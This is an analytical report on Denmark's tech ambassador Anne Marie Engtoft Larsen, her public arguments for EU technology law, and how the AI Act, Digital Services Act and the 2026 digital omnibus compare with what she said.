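# Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen on the EU AI Act and European technology regulation

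## Denmark's tech ambassador and the EU laws she spoke about

Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen, called Engtoft Meldgaard in later sources, was Denmark's tech ambassador from 2020 until August 2026. She represented the Danish government to technology companies, much as other ambassadors represent it to foreign states. During those six years, the European Union passed most of its current law on digital technology, including the AI Act, which sets duties for artificial intelligence according to the risk of its use, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and the protection of minors. Engtoft Larsen explained and defended these laws in public, often to the American companies that have to obey them, but she did not write or enforce them.

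### The post and its holder

Denmark created the post of tech ambassador in 2017, the first country to do so. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, argued that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", according to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017). The first ambassador, Casper Klynge, came from the embassy in Indonesia and left at the end of February 2020 for a job at Microsoft. Klynge had told a Danish newspaper that it was difficult to have meaningful discussions with the companies, The Copenhagen Post reported in *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* (Christian Wenande, 24 August 2020).

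Wenande reported that Engtoft Larsen would succeed Klynge. At 33 she became the youngest ambassador in Danish history. She came from the World Economic Forum. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Meet the Ambassador*, she had spent three years there bringing technology companies, governments and civil society together to discuss the obstacles to using new technology responsibly and at scale. Earlier she had advised politicians in the Danish parliament and sat on the board of the Danish Consumer Council. Her degrees are in international business, politics and development. Jeppe Kofod, the foreign minister who appointed her, wanted a relaunch, a "tech version 2.0" with clearer goals, that would encourage the technology giants to behave as good citizens.

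She began in Silicon Valley, but on 1 August 2023 the ministry moved the ambassador's office to Copenhagen and left a team in California to handle daily contact with companies. In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, by then foreign minister, gave as one reason the growing role of technology in politics, "particularly in EU". Engtoft Larsen said that the dialogue with the American companies had matured enough for her team to run it without her. That would be a considerable improvement since Klynge's time, but it is the ministry's judgement of its own work, and the announcement gives no example. Rasmussen's reason is easier to believe. By the summer of 2023 two large EU laws on platforms were in force and a third, on AI, was in its last months of negotiation, so an ambassador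 who wanted to influence such laws had good reason to move within a short flight of Brussels.

Engtoft Larsen left her ministry post around the middle of August 2026, though some web pages still give her old title. An organisation chart from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), dated 5 August, lists her as head of "Techplomacy", the ministry's name for its technology diplomacy. The ministry's chart of 21 August lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. On 7 September, Computerworld's *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er* (2026) reported that Engtoft Larsen had started three weeks earlier as chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish company that grew out of research at the Niels Bohr Institute and works on using light to carry information in quantum computers.

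### What Denmark wanted from tech diplomacy

Engtoft Larsen worked under two strategies. The first covered 2021 to 2023, and Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) summarises its three priorities. Denmark wanted responsible, democratic and secure technological development, technology that supported its own safety, and global digital rules based on democratic values and human rights. Companies were to take on responsibility in proportion to their size and impact. The ambassador had a global mandate, staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, and a new advisory council in Denmark.

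The ministry renewed the strategy in May 2024, and the emphasis shifted. Responsibility, democracy and security are all still there in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World* (2024), but competition between China and the United States now frames the whole document, and Europe's weakness as a maker of technology gets nearly as much attention as its strength as a maker of rules. The ministry sorted its work under four headings:

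- foreign-policy dialogue with the technology industry
- the governance of new technologies, AI and quantum technology above all
- security cooperation, including through NATO
- global norms and partnerships

On AI, it promised to pursue Danish priorities in international forums and in talks with the leading companies, to address short-term and long-term risks, and to hire a specialist in the technology.

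The ministry wrote in its introduction that "it is not enough to be those who make the rules", and later asked for lower burdens and costs for companies, a larger internal market and more joint European research. A list of the world's thirty largest technology companies by market value, as of February 2024, shows why: twenty-two were American, and two, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the software company SAP, were from the EU.

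The ministry also listed what tech diplomacy had achieved. It credited Denmark with winning the support of all 27 member states for the EU to have its own digital diplomacy, which by then had an office in Silicon Valley. It also listed Tech for Democracy, an initiative with more than 200 partners from governments, industry and civil society, as well as greater interest in new technology at NATO and exchanges with the industry about cyber threats and disinformation. These are diplomatic results, and the list doesn't include any company that changed a product or policy because Denmark asked it to.

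### Access without authority

Jovan Kurbalija, the head of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy, has pointed out that the post is limited because Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with companies, which is the EU's job. A tech ambassador from an EU country therefore cannot offer a company anything comparable to the binding treaties that ordinary ambassadors can help to negotiate. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Denmark may not loosen it for a company that promises to behave well, or write stricter rules on points the Act already settles.

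Denmark helps make such laws in the Council, where the governments of the member states vote. A proposal of this kind normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, as well as the agreement of the European Parliament. Denmark has about six million of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The Danish foreign ministry does not decide the country's position on digital law by itself, since other ministries are responsible for much of the subject.

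Engtoft Larsen was left with access to the companies, whatever persuasion she could manage, and a voice in Danish policy. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs is fairly open about this. In the 2024 strategy, it says dialogue with companies "must complement Danish and European tech legislation", and it expects Denmark to have most influence through a well-coordinated EU. The ministry's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* divides the work in two. The first half is raising issues and building relationships, as any embassy does, but with companies instead of a host government. The second is working on international rules through the EU, NATO, the UN and other governments. The staff also report on technological trends to Copenhagen. Denmark and Australia run a worldwide network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than thirty countries attend its yearly retreat.

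Kurbalija's point still allows for softer influence. A company deciding how to comply with a vague clause, or whether to launch a product in Europe, may well listen to a diplomat who knows what governments meant by the clause. But outsiders can seldom tell whether the diplomat changed what the company did.

### The four laws

Engtoft Larsen spoke about four EU laws. All four also apply to companies based outside the EU that serve people inside it, which is why they were relevant to people in California.

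**The GDPR**, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the oldest of these laws and has applied since 25 May 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground to handle personal data, such as consent or a contract, and must tell people what it does with their data. People can ask to see their data, correct it and in many cases have it deleted. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the law, and Ireland's takes the lead for many of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are there.

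**The Digital Services Act (DSA)** requires platforms to give users a way to report illegal content, explain decisions to remove posts, and let users contest those decisions. Other laws define which content is illegal. The DSA also forbids advertising to minors based on profiling. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. They must assess every year the risks their services pose to areas such as elections, fundamental rights and the wellbeing of minors, reduce those risks, and undergo independent audits. These duties began for the first of the large services in late August 2023, and the whole law has applied since 17 February 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest services and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

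**The Digital Markets Act (DMA)** regulates the market power of "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly reach their customers without them. A gatekeeper may not, for instance, rank its own products above those of rivals or combine personal data from its different services without consent, and it must let users install apps from outside its own store. The law has applied since 2 May 2023. In September 2023 the Commission named the first six gatekeepers, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, which had until March 2024 to comply. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

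**The AI Act** entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It mostly regulates uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It bans some uses, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies may sell systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits, but they must first assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Transparency duties cover a wider range of systems. People must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026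 as the date for the transparency duties and most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because its scheme is based on uses and nobody can list in advance what people will use these models for. Their developers must document each model, inform the companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The chapter has applied to new models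 since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the chapter, and since 2 August 2026 it can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a banned use, the maximum is 7 per cent or €35 million.

### How much her statements can show

As ambassador, Engtoft Larsen spoke for the Danish government, so her praise for an EU law that Denmark had supported tells us little about what she privately thought of it. The two strategies offer a rough way to separate her own views from the government's. Where her remarks repeat the strategies, it is safest to read them as Danish policy, even when they sound like dissent. For example, a tech ambassador who said in 2024 that Europe must build technology as well as regulate it was repeating her ministry's published position. Where she was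 more specific or sharper than the strategies, her remarks probably show her own judgement, though her ministry may have cleared those words too.

The laws changed while Engtoft Larsen was commenting on them, so the date of each statement matters. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and that draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and Council worked one out during the negotiations and reached a political agreement on the whole law only in December 2023. A statement of hers from 2021 about "the AI rules" therefore concerns a bill about uses such as hiring and policing, and one from most of 2023 concerns a text whose most disputed part was still unsettled. Neither is an assessment of the law as it stands. What she said about the DSA before the autumn of 2022 also predates the final law.

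Not every statement by "Denmark's tech ambassador" from these years is hers, since the OECD's profile *Ditte Bjerregaard*, online in May 2025, lists Bjerregaard as acting tech ambassador. A job title on an undated page is also poor evidence of when she said something. The World Economic Forum's *Anne Marie Meldgaard*, for example, gives her new job at the top and her old one in the text below. The Danish Film Institute's entry for *Techplomacy* (2026), a documentary by Susanne Kovács about her time in the post, describes her as "pushing for regulation, accountability, and digital rights". That is a fair summary of her public role, but the wording isn't hers. She has had a new employer since August 2026. When she called for more Danish and European investment in quantum technology in Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026), she was speaking for a company that wants some of that investment.

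## Her case for the AI Act and the Digital Services Act in Silicon Valley

Engtoft Larsen made her fullest public argument for European technology law in an April 2023 interview with Courtney Radsch, a research fellow at UCLA School of Law. Tech Policy Press, a non-profit site about technology and democracy, published the transcript as *A Conversation with Denmark's Tech Ambassador* (Hendrix, 2023). At the time, ChatGPT had been public for less than five months and the AI Act was still a bill. The GDPR was the only EU law Engtoft Larsen mentioned by name. She otherwise spoke of "AI regulation" and "the new EU regulation", and it was Radsch who brought up the Digital Services Act. Matching her remarks to particular articles of these laws therefore requires some interpretation.

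### Unelected companies, ordinary rules

Her argument starts from the power of technology companies, which she said now influence Danish society, markets and democracy at least as much as foreign states do, but "you can't elect them or un-elect them". Their staff in California, she said, do not go to work each morning wondering what matters to a Dane. In her view, technology is not neutral, because the people who design, sell and regulate it build their values into it. Two years earlier, Larsen (2021) had argued in *Fælles om den digitale fremtid* ("Together on the digital future") that elected governments and their citizens should set the framework for technology. She cited a survey for her ministry in which only 3 per cent of Danes wanted companies to set the guidelines themselves.

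She told Radsch that regulating the technology industry is not unusual, because "we regulate every other industry". She denied that Europe had an anti-American agenda. Silicon Valley's products had brought great opportunities but also drawbacks, she said, and Europe had been a little too slow to respond.

The comparison with other industries shows that regulating technology companies needs no special justification, but it doesn't show which rules are good. An American executive could accept the comparison and still think the AI Act badly drafted. She also overstated how little regulation the industry had faced. She told Radsch that technology companies had gone unregulated for decades, yet in the same conversation credited the GDPR with making them take privacy more seriously. In February 2024 she told a committee of the Danish parliament that the companies had operated for almost two decades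 with few restrictions, if any, according to the text in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger til det tekniske møde med Folketingets Digitaliseringsudvalg* (2024). The GDPR had by then applied for nearly six years. She was closer to the truth about social media, because the main EU law before the Digital Services Act, a directive from 2000, largely protected platforms from liability for what their users posted.

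The text of the Digital Services Act supports her against the charge of anti-Americanism. Its heaviest duties depend on a platform's number of users, so they apply to the Chinese-owned TikTok as well as Facebook. But most platforms of that size are American, and the duties affect their owners whatever lawmakers intended.

The last part of her argument concerns the time before good laws exist. Europe would not have "the perfect regulation tomorrow", so until then diplomats should tell companies what Denmark expects of them, including things no law requires. She had described this kind of diplomacy in the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *Updating diplomacy*, a post she signed in 2021. Modern diplomacy, in her account, began with envoys to other states after the Congress of Vienna in 1815, expanded to international organisations after the Second World War, and now has to include corporations.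 She listed four lessons from Denmark's first years of trying:

- Access to a company's headquarters makes a difference, but it takes time to reach people at the right level.
- A diplomat has to bring something to the table, and companies do want to understand what worries governments.
- Technology companies differ from one another as much as countries do.
- The work also helps ministries at home to make technology policy.

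These lessons are about how to do the job. The post mentions the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act once, as large packages the EU was debating, and doesn't argue for either.

### Making AI wait for the law

Engtoft Larsen defended the slow pace of the AI Act. She said that each of the EU's twenty-seven governments needs its own process, and that the EU designed its lawmaking to be slow so that citizens and civil society could influence it. In her view, the EU should not write rules for AI in weeks or even months, but generative AI was spreading through workplaces, schools and newspapers in that time. She reasoned that if lawmaking could not speed up, the use of AI should slow down, at least where a mistake could harm someone.

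She said it would be "great" if a business could use GPT-4 to save energy in its warehouse. For welfare benefits or legal matters she wanted much more caution, and in some cases no use at all until guard rails existed. The moratorium that Radsch mentioned came from an open letter that March, in which well-known signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Engtoft Larsen wanted restraint from the people who decide where to install models, and did not ask anyone to stop training them.

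Radsch described the arrest of an African American man after a facial recognition system matched him to a video from a state he had never visited. Engtoft Larsen replied that the courts could not rely on AI decisions alone. She said that some uses might need several rounds of verification or approval, that the decision had to be explainable, and that a human had to review it.

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 classifies uses of AI much as she did. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight sensitive areas, which include public benefits, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The benefits entry, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim support. The employment entry covers a system that monitors warehouse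 staff or assigns them tasks according to their behaviour, but no entry covers saving energy in the warehouse. Unless it profiles people, a tool in a listed area is exempt from the strict duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents.

The EU adopted a weaker form of the human review she demanded. Under Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not require them to review every decision. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biological traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is close to the repeated verification she asked for. But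 EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the double check disproportionate, so the rule might not have helped the man in Radsch's story.

The AI Act addresses explainability in Article 86, which the European Commission sets out on its *Article 86* page. A person can demand an explanation if an organisation relied on a high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A welfare office could do this without knowing why the model produced a particular score. If Engtoft Larsen meant that someone should be able to trace the machine's reasoning, the Act requires less than she described.

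She wanted safeguards to be in place before authorities used AI, but the AI Act does not impose that wait, and the use has come first. An authority may use AI to decide on benefits if it meets certain conditions. The Act doesn't impose those conditions until its high-risk duties apply, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed those duties. Other law still limits what a welfare office may do, above all the GDPR, which has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018.

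### The models behind the uses

Sorting AI by use works badly for a model with many uses. GPT-4 can help save energy in a warehouse, draft a letter refusing someone a benefit, or help a criminal write a convincing scam. Rules for welfare offices don't cover the scam. A flaw in the model may also affect every product built on it, and a welfare office that buys one of those products has little means of finding the flaw.

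The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is meant to fill this gap by placing duties on the developer wherever the model is used. The member states' negotiating position of December 2022 already had a section on general-purpose AI, but in April 2023 Engtoft Larsen proposed nothing like the risk tests that the chapter requires for the most capable models. As a diplomat speaking during the negotiations, she may have had reasons not to go into detail, but her public argument leaves the developer of a dangerous model with no legal duties.

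She described models as "coming close to general purpose technology", worried about deepfakes, and wanted policymakers to have full visibility of what the technology could do. The AI Act's documentation and testing duties partly provide that visibility.

Engtoft Larsen also wanted AI services that need less personal information, and developers who pay indigenous groups and other minorities for data in their languages. Denmark was publishing Danish datasets itself because it expected few other countries to do so. The AI Act's duties on training data and copyright don't require developers to pay anyone or train on less data. Radsch pointed out that generative AI depends on scraping enormous amounts of data, the opposite of what Engtoft Larsen hoped for. She did not answer that directly, and talked instead about the speed of the technology and the need for caution.

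### The Digital Services Act, mostly unnamed

Engtoft Larsen was almost certainly referring to the Digital Services Act when she said that "the new EU regulation" called for as little information as possible about people under 18. Her description goes further than the law. Article 28, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It bans profiled advertising only when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The article sets no general limit on the data a platform may collect about children, and it does not cover the "young adults" she also mentioned.

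Under the "reasonably certain" wording, a platform can comply without knowing many of its users' ages. The article does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, as the European Commission repeated in guidelines from 2025. Engtoft Larsen suggested solving this problem with a digital identity that tells a website only whether the user is over or under 18. In July 2025 the Commission presented a prototype app that works on this principle, and Denmark was one of the first five countries to test it. Engineers and privacy advocates had been discussing such systems for years, so the app's resemblance to her suggestion is not evidence that she influenced it.

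Her complaint about content moderation was more specific. Platforms employed many English-speaking moderators before American elections, she said, and very few for languages that hardly anyone on the West Coast speaks. She thought Danish democracy depended on having moderators who know Danish. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, but it sets no minimum. A year after the interview, these reports allowed a Danish government body to check her complaint. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy's *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024) compared eight platforms:

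| Platform | Danish-speaking moderators | Danish users per moderator |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 27 | 52,000 |
| YouTube | 18 | 289,000 |
| Snapchat | 15 | 178,000 |
| Facebook | 6, shared with Instagram | 733,000 |
| Instagram | 6, shared with Facebook | 633,000 |
| Pinterest | 1 | 1,200,000 |
| LinkedIn | 0 | no moderators |
| X | 0 | no moderators |

She was right about most of them. Language size can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook and Instagram had 42 moderators for Swedish and 15 for Finnish, which has about as many speakers as Danish. The figures, which come from the companies, are imperfect because some platforms count a person once for each language and software does most of the moderating. They are also out of date, since the first reports in the European Commission's new common format came out in February 2026. The Danish centre recommended a minimum number of moderators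 in each country, which neither the law nor Danish diplomacy had secured.

Engtoft Larsen also worried about Greenlandic, which the Digital Services Act does not help. Greenland and the Faroe Islands belong to the Kingdom of Denmark but not to the EU, and their languages are not official EU languages, so Denmark can only ask platforms to support them.

Radsch also asked whether platforms should decide which news outlets appear on them. Engtoft Larsen answered "No, of course" and recalled how Meta had briefly removed most Australian news from Facebook during a dispute over payment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) does not go as far. Article 14 requires platforms to consider media freedom and pluralism when they enforce their terms, and Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to media freedom and pluralism, but neither article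 forces a platform to carry news. The European Media Freedom Act (2024) comes closer to her position, because it normally requires a very large platform to give a recognised news outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting the outlet's content.

Payment for news falls under EU copyright law. Engtoft Larsen was unimpressed by the results. She said the payments covered perhaps one journalist per outlet per year, but gave no source for the figure.

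### Whether slow law can keep up

Radsch objected that governments had not yet worked out how to regulate social media, and that AI was moving faster. Radsch asked her whether there was time to regulate AI, or whether governments would be left making marginal changes.

Engtoft Larsen replied that technology does not move by itself, although people often talk about AI as a train going 250 miles an hour that one can only board or miss. A human being, she said, decides whether a patient talks to a doctor or to ChatGPT, and whether a parent who calls the municipality reaches a person. Governments can therefore rule out some uses and attach conditions to others while they work on the law.

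"We decide" is a good answer for public services, because a government chooses what its own welfare offices install. It is much weaker for everyone else, including the several million people with a free chatbot. By her own account, lawyers, universities and newspapers were already using the technology, and nobody had asked a government first.

Italy's response to ChatGPT supports her view better than her own arguments did. A few weeks earlier, as Radsch mentioned, the Italian data protection authority had restricted ChatGPT under the GDPR, which was not written with chatbots in mind. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April after adding privacy information and age checks. A law that is slow to pass can be applied quickly once it exists, provided its terms are general enough. The AI Act was less adaptable, since lawmakers had to add a whole chapter to cover the models behind chatbots.

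In *Updating diplomacy* she wrote that "we cannot wait 8, 10 or 15 years" to decide how technology should shape democracy. More than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act's high-risk duties, they had still not begun to apply. She told the Danish parliament in 2024 that the companies were ten steps ahead. She meant this as a reason for EU law and for dialogue with the companies, but in effect she also conceded much of Radsch's objection.

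### What the companies did

Another objection is that persuasion without power changes little. *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, made this case soon after the 2021 strategy came out. It said the technology companies "did not want to engage in diplomatic relations" and resisted changes that threatened profits, so governments had to regulate. It advised the ambassador to stop trying to change behaviour by talking to Silicon Valley's leaders, and to work on inequality through the ministry's existing programmes, the EU and the UN. The brief was judging her predecessor's years more than hers. Verdict, a business technology publication, gave a more favourable assessment four years after Denmark created the post. It said Denmark had not regulated the large companies as it might have liked, but neither had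 anyone else, and Denmark had an outsized role in discussions of how to do it.

Engtoft Larsen told parliament in 2024 that EU law was there to correct the imbalance of power and that dialogue was needed as well. She never claimed that dialogue was enough on its own, so the fair test is whether it got anything from companies that the law did not.

In *TechPlomacy in the news*, the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador lists an encouraging August 2021 headline from the Danish newspaper Politiken, in which the technology giants say that when Denmark speaks, they listen, right up to the top, though any company would say that to a newspaper. The Danish Film Institute's description of *Techplomacy*, the documentary that opened at the CPH:DOX festival in March 2026, is gloomier. It says she is up against "immensely powerful forces that write their own rules", with all progress at risk under the new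 Trump administration, and doesn't mention any company that changed course.

Engtoft Larsen told Radsch that companies were beginning to accept that they should know less about their users. Her one example was Apple. She acknowledged that customers liked privacy, which gave Apple a commercial reason to advertise it.

Her office has better evidence. One of its targets for 2021 to 2023 was to change companies' conduct in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 3* names three:

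- Google made Greenlandic and Faroese standard languages in its Play Store.
- TikTok came into immediate contact with Danish organisations, which wanted to limit the spread of footage of a Danish football star's heart attack that its algorithm was recommending.
- Apple approved the Danish government's coronavirus pass for its App Store faster.

On children's safety, *KPI 20*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, reports visits by three Danish ministers to the platforms and help with several urgent cases, but doesn't name a company or describe a case. In *KPI 2*, the office says it contributed "insights and perspectives" to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but it doesn't identify a provision that changed as a result.

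This account comes from the office itself, but the three named cases are specific enough to be believable. They also fit her first lesson about access to headquarters, since someone in Copenhagen had a definite problem and her team knew whom to call. The Greenlandic case is the most valuable, because no EU law could have required it. But each request required little of the company, and none affected how it collects data, ranks posts or makes money.

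## Whether European rules hold back innovation

In 2023 Engtoft Larsen wanted people to hold back with AI until the law was ready. By April 2024 she was more worried about European companies that could not grow. "Europe is seen as 27 different markets and 27 different jurisdictions", she told Euronews that month, as her ministry was setting out its new priorities. She said Europe had to "think more pan-European" about how start-ups expand if they were to stay instead of moving to the United States.

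This complaint is partly about rules, but not about the AI Act. A company that sells in every EU country faces 27 systems of tax, employment and company law, whereas the AI Act is one law where there might have been 27. In a paper on EU policy, the Danish Government credited the Act with creating the framework for a single European market in trustworthy AI, but under the same heading it asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. A single law can still be a burden if companies don't know how to comply with it.

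### The argument in Davos

Engtoft Larsen made her fullest remarks on innovation on 21 January 2026, at a panel in Davos on technology for governments. Thian's *Lessons from Europe on strengthening sovereignty through GovTech innovation* gives these remarks as quotations and paraphrases, so the order of her argument below is a reconstruction.

Engtoft Larsen said Europe has the talent. It has been a net exporter of AI talent, and she called the idea that it has no culture of innovation or science "BS". Thian cites an unnamed report that Europe has 30 per cent more AI professionals per head than the United States and nearly three times as many as China. Both points suggest that Europe trains plenty of people, but being a net exporter means that more of them leave than arrive, and a headcount doesn't distinguish a bank's data analyst from someone who can build a leading model.

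Engtoft Larsen thought Europe had concentrated so much on rules that it had neglected the investment its entrepreneurs need. "We're not going to regulate ourselves to success", she said. Her claim was about political attention, not that the rules had driven the money away. It is hard to test, because the officials who draft AI law do not decide where pension funds invest. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative German MEP Axel Voss, gave her view some support. He told Jahangir (2025), in *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More*, that the Commission had started many good technology programmes but many member states had then invested too little in them.

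Her most specific point was about what happens to start-ups once they succeed. A start-up usually raises money in rounds, selling part of itself each time. Series A follows an early "seed" round and typically pays for turning a product into a business. Series B pays for expansion, and Series C for larger-scale growth, often in new countries. Investors normally get their money back only at the "exit", when another company buys the start-up or its shares go on sale on a stock exchange.

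Engtoft Larsen said that after a Series B or C funding round, only American companies can afford to buy European start-ups, so Europe needs "a better exit market". If she is right, Europe pays for the risky early years and an American owner gets the later profits. Founders who expect an American buyer also have a reason to move early.

The word "only" is too strong, since the Dutch company ASML put €1.3 billion into the Series C round of Mistral, the French AI developer, in September 2025. But Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in 2024 that close to 30 per cent of the European start-ups that grew to be worth over a billion dollars had moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, most of them to the United States. The AI Act can't have been the reason, because it was not yet law. Zendesk, a software company founded in Copenhagen,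 moved to the United States in 2009, nine years before the GDPR applied.

In Computerworld in September 2026, she again warned of foreign takeovers, this time in quantum technology. By then she was speaking for Sparrow Quantum, which has a commercial interest in the public investment she called for.

In Davos, Engtoft Larsen rejected protectionism, which could mean blocking American buyers or making public bodies buy European products: "You cannot protect a way to success." She did not want to buy a worse product because it was European. She wanted governments to prioritise their own digitalisation, which would give local companies a market to grow in. Achim Berg, a German adviser on government technology who was on the same panel, said that successful American companies get at least half their orders from the government. That can't be true of Apple or Meta, but a large public customer does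 help a young company survive.

But it does not give the company a European buyer. That would require Europe to have larger stock markets, more pension money invested in growth companies, or more technology companies rich enough to make acquisitions. Thian reports no proposal from her on any of these.

She ended up wanting both rules and investment, which she said could be "paired in a beautiful way". Thian gives no example of hers, but one might be a hospital that is more willing to buy diagnostic software from an unknown start-up because the law has made the company document its tests. An investor may also pay more for a company that can sell the same product in 27 countries. Whether this happens depends on the cost of complying with the rules, which the digital omnibus was supposed to reduce.

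### What the digital omnibus changed

Engtoft Larsen said in Davos that the omnibus, then a two-month-old proposal, would not "make or break" a European innovation's chances of becoming an internationally successful technology. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, contained the omnibus's provisions on AI. A separate proposal dealt with data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents.

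The part on AI is now law. Parliament approved it in June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It makes these main changes to the AI Act:

- **Later dates.** The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
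- **Less paperwork.** Small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, may describe a high-risk system on a simplified form. Small and medium-sized companies may also simplify parts of their quality management, which previously only companies with fewer than ten employees could do.
- **Narrower scope.** AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get equivalent requirements under its own law.
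- **Softer training duty.** Companies must help their staff to understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they reach a sufficient level.
- **A new ban.** Nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Developers of general image tools must have reasonable safeguards against both.

The ban applies from December 2026, according to the Council statement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Companies whose image and text generators were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking the output as artificial. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the omnibus for a broad pause. The dates for the chapter on general-purpose models, which concerns the largest developers most, did not change.

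The other part is unfinished. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported the next day that talks would start once Parliament had its own position. The governments want to reduce the number of cookie banners and allow limited use of sensitive personal data in developing AI, with extra safeguards.

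### Too much law or too little

Many European companies thought the AI Act mattered more than Engtoft Larsen did. In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, called for a two-year "clock-stop" because they had too little time to comply. Kroet (2025) reported the call in the Euronews article *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*, alongside an interview with Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's minister for digital affairs.

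Stage Olsen told Kroet that there were "no sacred cows" among the EU's digital laws. She said that if the EU could simplify the AI Act or require fewer reports, "it would be stupid not to do so". She denied that this was a response to American pressure, and said Europe had to simplify for its own sake if it wanted to lead in any technology. Denmark had just taken over the presidency of the Council, and would be in charge of finding compromises between the governments until December. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that Denmark's programme for the presidency promised simpler rules for businesses. The Danish government also proposed delaying the high-risk requirements by a year, according to MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay*.

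So Engtoft Larsen was playing down a reform that her own government had spent six months promoting. She did not oppose it, and her ministry had also asked for lower burdens in its 2024 strategy. But the ministry had asked for lower burdens and more investment without ranking them, whereas she ranked them in Davos, and that ranking was probably her own.

Stage Olsen gave a narrower reason in October 2025, in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*: the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and "if they can't comply, what's the point?" A standard turns a vague duty, such as using data of good quality, into tests that an engineer can carry out, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, the company, or a lawyer it pays, has to guess what the law requires. Parliament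 and the Council accepted this in the omnibus, which states that late standards and late national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". This is good evidence that the burden is real. It supports finishing the standards, but gives no reason to think that the duties themselves are wrong.

Zenner took roughly this position, supporting a short delay for specific parts of the Act but not reopening it. Zenner warned that if politicians couldn't explain a delay clearly, other countries might conclude that the EU no longer believed in its own law.

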